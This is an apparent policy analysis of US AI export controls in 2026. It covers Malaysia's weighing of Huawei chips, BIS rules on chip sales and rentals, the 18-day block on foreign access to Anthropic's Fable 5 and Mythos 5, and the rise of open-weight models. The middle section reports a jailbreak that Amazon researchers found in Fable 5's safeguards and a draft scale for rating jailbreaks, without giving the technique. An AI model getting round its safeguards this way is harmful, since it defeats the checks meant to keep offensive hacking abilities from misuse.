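In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a much larger project. The government has set aside 2 billion ringgit, about $494 million, to gain more control over national data (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*).

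Malaysia was reviewing the Ascend 910C, one of the models that BIS had named, but had signed nothing. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, noted that no government had yet openly defied the warning. If Malaysia went ahead, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

Malaysian officials regarded the decision as purely commercial, according to a Bloomberg source cited in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026). That fits the project fairly well, since a government that wants to search its own records and run a model of moderate size does not need the world's fastest processor. Huawei also planned to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI and develop 200 local partners over three years, which the communications minister welcomed on 8 September,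 according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026). A later return to Nvidia would be more expensive once programmers had learned on Huawei's software.

American restrictions had not cut Malaysia off from Nvidia in September, because the Diffusion Rule's cap never applied and BIS did not add its licence requirement for Malaysia until November. If fear of restrictions influenced the choice, the concern was about future American measures.

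### Why Washington watches Southeast Asia

Chinese companies that cannot import Nvidia's best chips have been using them in Southeast Asian data centres, which concerns American officials more than Huawei's sales in the region do. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

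In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The law treated these two acts differently. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the servers, wherever it put them, but generally didn't need one to rent time on somebody else's servers in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad.

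Malaysia has a lot at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, counts 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the same 117 as "approved" projects, so many are probably unfinished.

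### The guidance of May 2026

BIS first dealt with chips that Chinese companies buy for themselves abroad. Since 17 November 2023 it had required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to these companies, even in countries such as Malaysia. Its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left some exporters unsure whether that requirement still applied.

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls this an opening that the Commerce Department created, and says it is unclear how many chips went through it in the following year. On 31 May 2026, BIS wrote in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that it had stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement only for buyers without a parent company from China or another embargoed country. It also told legitimate data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did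 not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that trade lawyers expected a more limited effect because overseas subsidiaries already faced the requirement. The guidance also did not restrict renting, so a Chinese company that could not buy 1,000 GB300s for its own building in Johor could still rent 1,000 from a Malaysian company there.

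### Renting, in Congress and at BIS

In January 2026 the House tried to close the rental route with the Remote Access Security Act, which it passed by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The 2018 export control act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of an item. The bill would add remote access, so that BIS could license the rental itself.

BIS released an interim rule in mid-November 2026 without waiting for Congress, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Under existing law, BIS had to base the licence requirement on the chip and what the seller knows about its future use. The House bill would let BIS require a licence for a Chinese customer's tenancy itself, without having to argue that the tenancy counts as a transfer of the chips. This difference matters most for chips already in place when the tenant arrives.

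Several situations in Johor show who needs a licence now.

| Situation in Johor | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys advanced AI chips | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| An American cloud company buys the same chips for its own data centre | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| The American company buys chips knowing that the site will supply Chinese companies above the threshold | Yes |
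| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys advanced AI chips | Yes, since November 2023 |
| An operator already supplies Chinese companies above the threshold | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |

The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so a third rack takes an operator past it. BIS adds together the capacity that all Chinese customers use. Three Chinese tenants with 80 chips each would exceed the threshold, though none would alone. BIS also combines "linked" data centres, which share work or copy data over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its tenants between two connected buildings.

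A cloud company therefore has to know the headquarters and ultimate parent of every large customer, how much capacity each one uses, and whether any of this changes during the contract. This can be hard. In the Alibaba case, an operator that checked only its immediate customer would have found Speedmatrix, a company registered in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

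BIS also removed a common exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small proportion of American parts. A server assembled in Malaysia with a controlled American chip is still subject to the rule. Operators that already supply Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

### What operators and governments did

Lenders pulled back before BIS published the rule. On 13 November, bankers said they had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). They were reacting to the smuggling investigation and to controls they expected.

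A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed in Southeast Asia might never materialise. Operators had apparently reserved electricity for Chinese customers who had not yet committed, because a penalty for unused power could cost less than missing the boom. Some of that capacity might therefore have failed to materialise even without the rule. The damage will also vary between sites, because many data centres run ordinary cloud services for shops and social media, and BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users.

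The Malaysian government complied quickly. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rule and asked Washington what the rule meant for services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix. Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell operators not to host or serve any of the seven.

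A week later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia had accepted an American condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). But he said Malaysia would not stop Chinese companies from investing there and producing for their own markets. He said of the American condition that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its semiconductor industry. Malaysia is cautious with both countries because both invest heavily there. In the first nine months of 2026 the United States was its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

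Singapore has begun talks with Washington about "trusted access" for its companies, and Brazil is watching developments, according to *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026), which relays the views of the investment adviser deVere Group. China's commerce ministry objected that the rule interferes with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies.

### What happened to the Chinese tenants

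In the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that money would rent about 4,300 chips for a year, more than 20 times the new threshold if they were GB300s. A developer that needs this many chips cannot stay under the limit at one site.

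Supply had been tightening for some weeks. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, wrote that Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity at smaller European cloud companies in early November. The November rule closes that route too, because the threshold applies worldwide. Nvidia had also told its cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of capacity for non-Chinese customers, and Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

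Chinese analysts expect some of this demand to move to domestic chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes one who thinks Huawei and Cambricon processors can already handle many inference tasks. The analysts concede that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models could persist for quite some time. More Chinese demand for Ascend chips would leave Huawei with fewer to export.

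### Huawei's sales abroad beside American ones

The rented data centres in Johor are unlikely to switch to Huawei chips in the near future, although the critics' reasoning implies that a country that now needs American permission for each shipment should turn to Huawei. Chinese tenants went to Malaysia largely because it had Nvidia chips they could not get at home. They can already rent Huawei chips in China, so an operator that switched would lose its main attraction for them. This could change if Huawei makes enough chips for Chinese cloud companies to serve their foreign customers from abroad.

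Huawei publishes no figures for AI chip sales outside China, and the known amounts are tiny. Apart from the eight chips in Skyvast's cloud, which Huawei says it did not sell in Malaysia, the public evidence is mostly of offers. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910Bs to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei is also competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration has worked on a rival bid.

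| Country | Huawei AI chips | American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Eight in the 2025 cloud; an unstated number under consideration | No published total; Google alone has a $15 billion project |
| UAE | Offered in 2025; no known government order | 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in 2025; no limit for named buyers since July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Offered in 2025; no known government order | 35,000 GB300s approved for Humain in 2025 |
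| Egypt | Bid for a government data centre | Rival bid in preparation |

The Malaysian project would raise Huawei's total without changing the comparison much. If half of the $494 million goes on chips and an Ascend 910C costs $25,000, Malaysia would get about 10,000 of them. At roughly 12,000 TPP each, they would match the performance of about 2,000 GB300s, or 6% of G42's first approval. Huawei could supply them, since 2,000 GB300 equivalents is about 3% of the lowest estimate Feith cites for its 2026 output.

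The project would also be small inside Malaysia. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 35,000 GB300s, so if only 1% of the country's 23,500 megawatts went to such chips, Malaysia would have about 82,000 of them, and Huawei would supply a little over 2% of its AI computing power. The order would matter to Huawei mainly as an example to show other governments, and to Washington because the chips would process confidential state data.

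### Substitution, bargaining or hedging

In late October, before Malaysia had signed with Huawei, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Anwar and asked for American companies to have a part in the project. Malaysia had let Huawei into its 5G programme alongside the Swedish company Ericsson, and Rubio argued that American companies deserved similar treatment in AI. Washington offered $50 million, about a tenth of the project's cost. Bloomberg reported on 9 December that Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China*, 2026).

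A longer Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), adds that IBM would lead the American group, which would include Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division. American chip controls would not affect the group's system. Malaysian officials had planned a single platform for all government data, including classified files, and were unhappy with the request. They now have to work out how the two systems will fit together and which data each will hold.

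This looks most like hedging, with the duplication partly imposed from outside. It is not full substitution, because Malaysia has not replaced American chips with Chinese ones in the data centres that earn the country money. Nor does it look like bargaining, in which Malaysia would have used Huawei's offer to get something better from Washington. Malaysia did get $50 million and an exemption from a licensing problem, but its officials are reluctant and have to redesign their plan, and they seem to have wanted Huawei's system for its own sake.

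The Huawei contract will make Malaysia's motives clearer than the announcements have. If Malaysia takes the American money and the Chinese half shrinks or never arrives, the September reports probably helped it to bargain. If it pays for both and keeps buying new chips for both after the $50 million is gone, it is protecting itself against losing either supplier. Putting the classified files on the Chinese system would suggest that it trusts American suppliers less than its trade figures imply, although Malaysia may never disclose where those files are.

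Private operators' purchases would be better evidence of substitution, because these companies spend their own money and have less reason to please either government. So far, Malaysian operators have cut off blacklisted customers, lost financing and asked for clearer American rules, but none is known to have ordered Ascend chips to replace Nvidia's. If a Johor company did so for customers who could legally have used Nvidia chips, that would be the first real sign of the shift Sacks warned about in 2025.

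## The June 2026 block on foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the two newest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days and covered allies as well as rivals. Foreign politicians reacted strongly, but there is much less evidence that foreign customers changed what they bought.

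### Foreign members of Project Glasswing

The dispute began with an earlier model, Mythos, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack without human help. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general sale and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so they could repair their software before hackers had a comparable tool. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the 12 launch partners were all American technology or financial companies. About 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

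Foreign governments and companies wanted Mythos for the same reason. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that foreign diplomats were frustrated even before the June order because Glasswing had started with only American participants. In the spring, the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Press reports suggested the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

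Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that this customer led the administration to first threaten Anthropic with export controls, a couple of weeks before the June order. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Anthropic released its next public model. So officials were considering export controls before anyone reported a problem with that model's safeguards.

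### Release and shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set the filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

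Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way around some of its safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

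Senior officials met on Friday morning. White House officials told Cai and Haslett (2026), for *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that they felt they had "proof". They wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and held three calls with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the risk they feared. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that nobody in the government had previously called Fable 5 a national security threat.

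At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Lutnick gave no reason.

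The order applied only to foreign persons and did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check quickly which users were foreign persons. An email address or a credit card doesn't show whether a user in California is a permanent resident or has a work visa. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the same problem affects customers who build a model into their own software. For example, if an American bank had put Fable 5 into an internal tool and a contractor from India used it, the bank could have made an unlicensed export without noticing. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

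### Negotiation and return, 13 June to 1 July

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider currently impossible. On Wednesday Amodei and President Trump attended the same discussion at the G7 summit in France, where Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

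The government restored access in two steps. On Friday 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Everyone else still needed a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On Tuesday 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

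In exchange, Anthropic changed its product and promised closer cooperation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. The filter also stops more harmless programming work. The company made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
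- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing capacity for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion resembles the foreign availability test in export law, since a jailbreak scores low on it if weaker, widely available models can already do the same thing.

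Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer than the public for access. The government had also lifted the controls on Mythos 5, but as of 30 June Anthropic had restored the model only to American organisations and was still coordinating with officials about international partners. In practice, a European bank in the programme still depended on the US government's approval, though the law no longer required it.

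### What officials and Anthropic each said

Officials said they had asked Anthropic for a fix and it had refused. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, alleged that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and would not fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Sacks said the company had put continued sales of a consumer model ahead of safety. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Others complained that Anthropic had not honoured an executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to submit leading models for voluntary testing.

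Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A person close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue, and the company said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if the government treated every such finding this way.

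Later tests support Anthropic on the narrow point. The company reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models. Anthropic also says that Commerce's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were very strong. The government had published no evidence of its own. If Anthropic described the finding accurately, blocking Fable 5 denied foreign hackers nothing they could not get from a Chinese company.

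The government had a better argument for the block than the particular finding. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's capabilities, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. One small gap might be a sign of larger ones, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a broad way around the safeguards. But the same argument applies to any strong model with safeguards, as Jassy had told Bessent, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies.

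An export control was also a strange way to address a jailbreak. An American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one, but the order barred only foreigners. It cut off both only because Anthropic could not tell them apart and took Fable 5 offline for everyone. With reliable nationality checks, Fable 5 would have stayed online for Americans, including any who knew about the jailbreak.

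A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about Fable 5. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Officials could have removed a suspicious customer or required a fix for a faulty filter without a general block. Only the wish for more time to repair government systems called for one, and a block that let Americans keep using the models would have served even that purpose poorly.

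Many observers suspected that the order was partly punishment for Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the June order as proof that the department had been right to drop Anthropic. The department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute, and officials pointed out that the White House had led the effort to repair relations with Anthropic afterward.

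Both sides compromised. Anthropic had described the problem as minor but fixed it within weeks, and it agreed to more testing before release. Officials lifted the controls without getting safeguards that were impossible to bypass. The government probably didn't need an export control to apply this pressure, since two weeks later it got OpenAI to change its plans with a request.

### Was GPT-5.6 restricted too?

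Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) wrote in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, a July article in Lawfare, that the administration had extended the restrictions to GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next model. They are right about the effect, but the claim is legally misleading because no export licence was involved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved.

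| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after general release | Before release |
| Formal scope | Foreign persons only | All customers, American and foreign |
| Who could use it | Nobody | About 20 approved companies at first |
| General access | Returned on 1 July | Began on 9 July |

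OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but not government approval of each customer. The company said this should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration. When OpenAI announced the full release, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it, because the June executive order bars mandatory licensing and companies decide when to release their models (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

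A foreign customer might not care much about the distinction, since in both cases Washington helped decide when the customer could use an American model. But a company can plan around a late launch more easily than around a tool that stops working on a Friday night. GPT-5.6 users waited 13 days for a new model, while Fable 5 users lost one they already had.

### Weights, outputs and remote use

The legal strength of the June order depends on what Commerce thought Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and the use of a model running on Anthropic's servers.

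Export law fits model weights best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would have let every foreign customer keep using the models while shutting out Anthropic's own foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at the leading American laboratories, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule exempts.

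Commerce has less room to control outputs. It can plausibly require a licence for instructions for a cyber weapon, but not as easily for a recipe or a translation. Blocking every answer made legal sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the two kinds of output, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The order's restriction on remote use was its broadest part and had the weakest basis. BIS had expressly left remote use unrestricted in the Diffusion Rule, which it wrote 17 months earlier.

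Lutnick cited powers over civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him what facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The order covered every country, so Commerce would have to argue that access for a hospital in Lyon could end up helping Chinese or Russian intelligence. Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to "diversion risks", but the public parts do not explain them.

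The four members also asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice and consultation between agencies that Congress requires before officials control an emerging technology. Acting by letter was faster, but it meant that no one outside the government saw an assessment of foreign alternatives.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He doubted that the powers it used were meant for AI systems that the public can use over a network. He also raised the constitutional protection of free speech, because courts have treated published code as speech. Encryption developers relied on similar arguments in the 1990s. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the order ended before a court could settle these questions. If the Senate passes the Remote Access Security Act, a similar order could rest on firmer law,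 which would give foreign customers more reason to prepare for one.

### The clash with the export drive

When Lutnick sent the letter, his department was accepting applications for the American AI Exports Program. Applications closed on 30 June, the day the controls ended. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that officials willing to deny all foreign users America's best models no longer cared about the program's strategy. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation against national security.

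The conflict was worse for models than it would have been for chips. A government that owns a data centre full of Nvidia chips can keep running them if Washington stops new sales, but customers who rent a model lose it as soon as the company switches it off. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the block might be a one-off, but expected companies in the program to prepare for losing one layer of their package. Some can do so easily. Salesforce's package already uses models from several companies, so it would still work without one of them, though less well. A customer who fears that Washington might cut off all American models would need a foreign one in reserve.

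The block did not deter American companies from applying, though many of the 78 applicants had probably prepared their proposals before 12 June. The number of applications does not show whether foreign governments, such as Indonesia's or Poland's, have changed their minds about signing contracts. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association worried that the US government might start to favour some American companies over others. Foreign buyers might then choose an American supplier for its standing with the US government as well as for its product.

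### Speeches, launches and budgets

Politicians in allied countries used the block to argue for national AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said two days later that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the block another wake-up call for Europe. In Britain, the MP and former armed forces minister Al Carns said a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, warned that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and the hospitals Carns mentioned could still use Anthropic's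 older models.

For India the stakes are partly commercial. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, is to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build Claude-based products for banks, hospitals and public bodies, according to Anthropic. Under the June order, most of these employees would have needed a licence to use the two newest models. Four months earlier, at India's AI Impact Summit, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy". The order covered every foreigner, which made that offer harder to believe.

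Competitors moved quickly. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to control their own systems.

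Graylin and Rosenwasser think all three launches were responses to the block. The slogans may well have been written in response, and the companies could have moved their launch dates. But training and testing a large model takes more than a day, so Z.ai had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and Rio's model was probably under way too. The launches are good evidence that rivals saw an opportunity but weak evidence that customers did.

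Most of the government plans also predate the block. The European Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package, covering chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software, earlier in June. Canada published its national AI strategy in the week of the block, too soon to be a reaction. Kerry cites a count of some 135 state-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries. Governments take months to budget for such projects, so nearly all of these must have existed before 12 June. A new count in 2027, with the date and amount of each commitment, would be much better evidence of the block's effect.

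Bracy mentions a Wired report that dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations were leaving American technology companies, or planning to, because they feared a "kill switch". This is closer to evidence of contracts moving to other suppliers, but it concerns American technology in general and includes plans as well as completed moves. The block probably strengthened an already growing trend.

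Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. Leicht added that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

### Kerry's comparison with Snowden

Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on NSA surveillance. Press reports wrongly claimed the agency was tapping directly into American internet companies' servers. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for European providers, and Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet. The administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court still struck down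 two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

Kerry thinks officials repeated this mistake with the Anthropic order, treating allies as adversaries and considering the commercial damage only afterwards. The comparison is persuasive about how long distrust lasts, but less so about sales. In 2026, 13 years after Snowden's disclosures, the European Commission was still proposing ways to reduce dependence on American cloud companies, so most customers had evidently stayed. Europeans were angry enough to change laws and bring court cases, but their governments and companies still found American services hard to replace.

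The two cases also differ in what a worried customer can do. After 2013, a customer could ask an American company to store its data in Europe, which answered part of the complaint. Moving Fable 5 to a server in Frankfurt would not have helped in June 2026, because Lutnick's order covered every destination and every foreign person. But customers can now download a capable open-weight model and keep it, which they could not do in 2013. If distrust leads to more switching this time, open-weight models will probably be the reason.

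### Did foreign customers leave?

Anthropic's revenue shows no sign that customers left en masse. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, it rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, which began on the day Fable 5 came back. Growth did slow, from 144% to 47%, and the quarterly increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Investors were not discouraged for long either. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its last funding round before the block, and Sacra values it at $1.5 trillion after its stock market listing in November.

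These totals cannot settle the question, because they combine American and foreign customers and the company was growing fast. Suppose, to use invented figures, that foreign customers provide 40% of revenue and moved 5% of their business elsewhere after June. Anthropic would have lost 2% of its third-quarter revenue, about $340 million. It would have grown 47% instead of 50%, a difference too small to separate from the effect of a competitor's new model or a shortage of computing capacity.

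The block was also a mild test of customers' loyalty. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could go back to one they had used the week before. Fable 5 was still in an introductory period, when Anthropic included it in subscriptions and probably bore much of the cost (Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*). A customer who lost it for 18 days had little reason to cancel. A ban on all of Anthropic's models, or one that lasted six months, might have had a very different result.

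Worried customers may have added a supplier without leaving the old one. The research firm Gartner warned clients that governments would probably intervene again, and Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, recommended that companies plan for the sudden loss of an AI model. A company that follows this advice might keep paying Anthropic and also test GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Anthropic's revenue from that company would not fall, at least until the company decided that the backup was good enough.

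Anthropic's stock market prospectus warned investors that it could lose revenue and customer relationships because of government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning is limited evidence that customers had left, because companies have to disclose such risks and tend to list every plausible one.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would reveal more, because the two companies sell similar services to similar customers but only Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were using. If foreign buyers blamed Anthropic for its poor relations with Washington, its foreign sales should have grown more slowly than OpenAI's after July, with no such gap in the United States. If they lost trust in American suppliers generally, both companies' foreign sales should have slowed while Chinese and European developers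 gained. The comparison requires each company's sales by country, not just company-wide totals, for several months before and after June. It would also have to allow for GPT-5.6, which went on general sale eight days after Fable 5 returned and could have won customers by being better.

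## Chinese open-weight models as the alternative

Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could have downloaded a Chinese model the same evening. No other substitute for American AI is available as quickly, and by then most of the popular open-weight models were Chinese. Much of the growth in the use of these models took place among American companies, which could buy almost any American model they wanted. This weakens the argument, common among critics of export controls, that the growth proves restrictions drive customers away.

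### Why nobody can take back a copy

Open-weight models often come with a licence that lets anyone modify them and sell services based on them. Once a hospital in Lyon has the weights on its own disks, the developer and the US and Chinese governments cannot withdraw them. The hospital can also run the model without sending patients' data abroad. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that running models on trusted domestic equipment has this advantage, but warns that buyers still need to check for risks in the weights, the training and the surrounding software.

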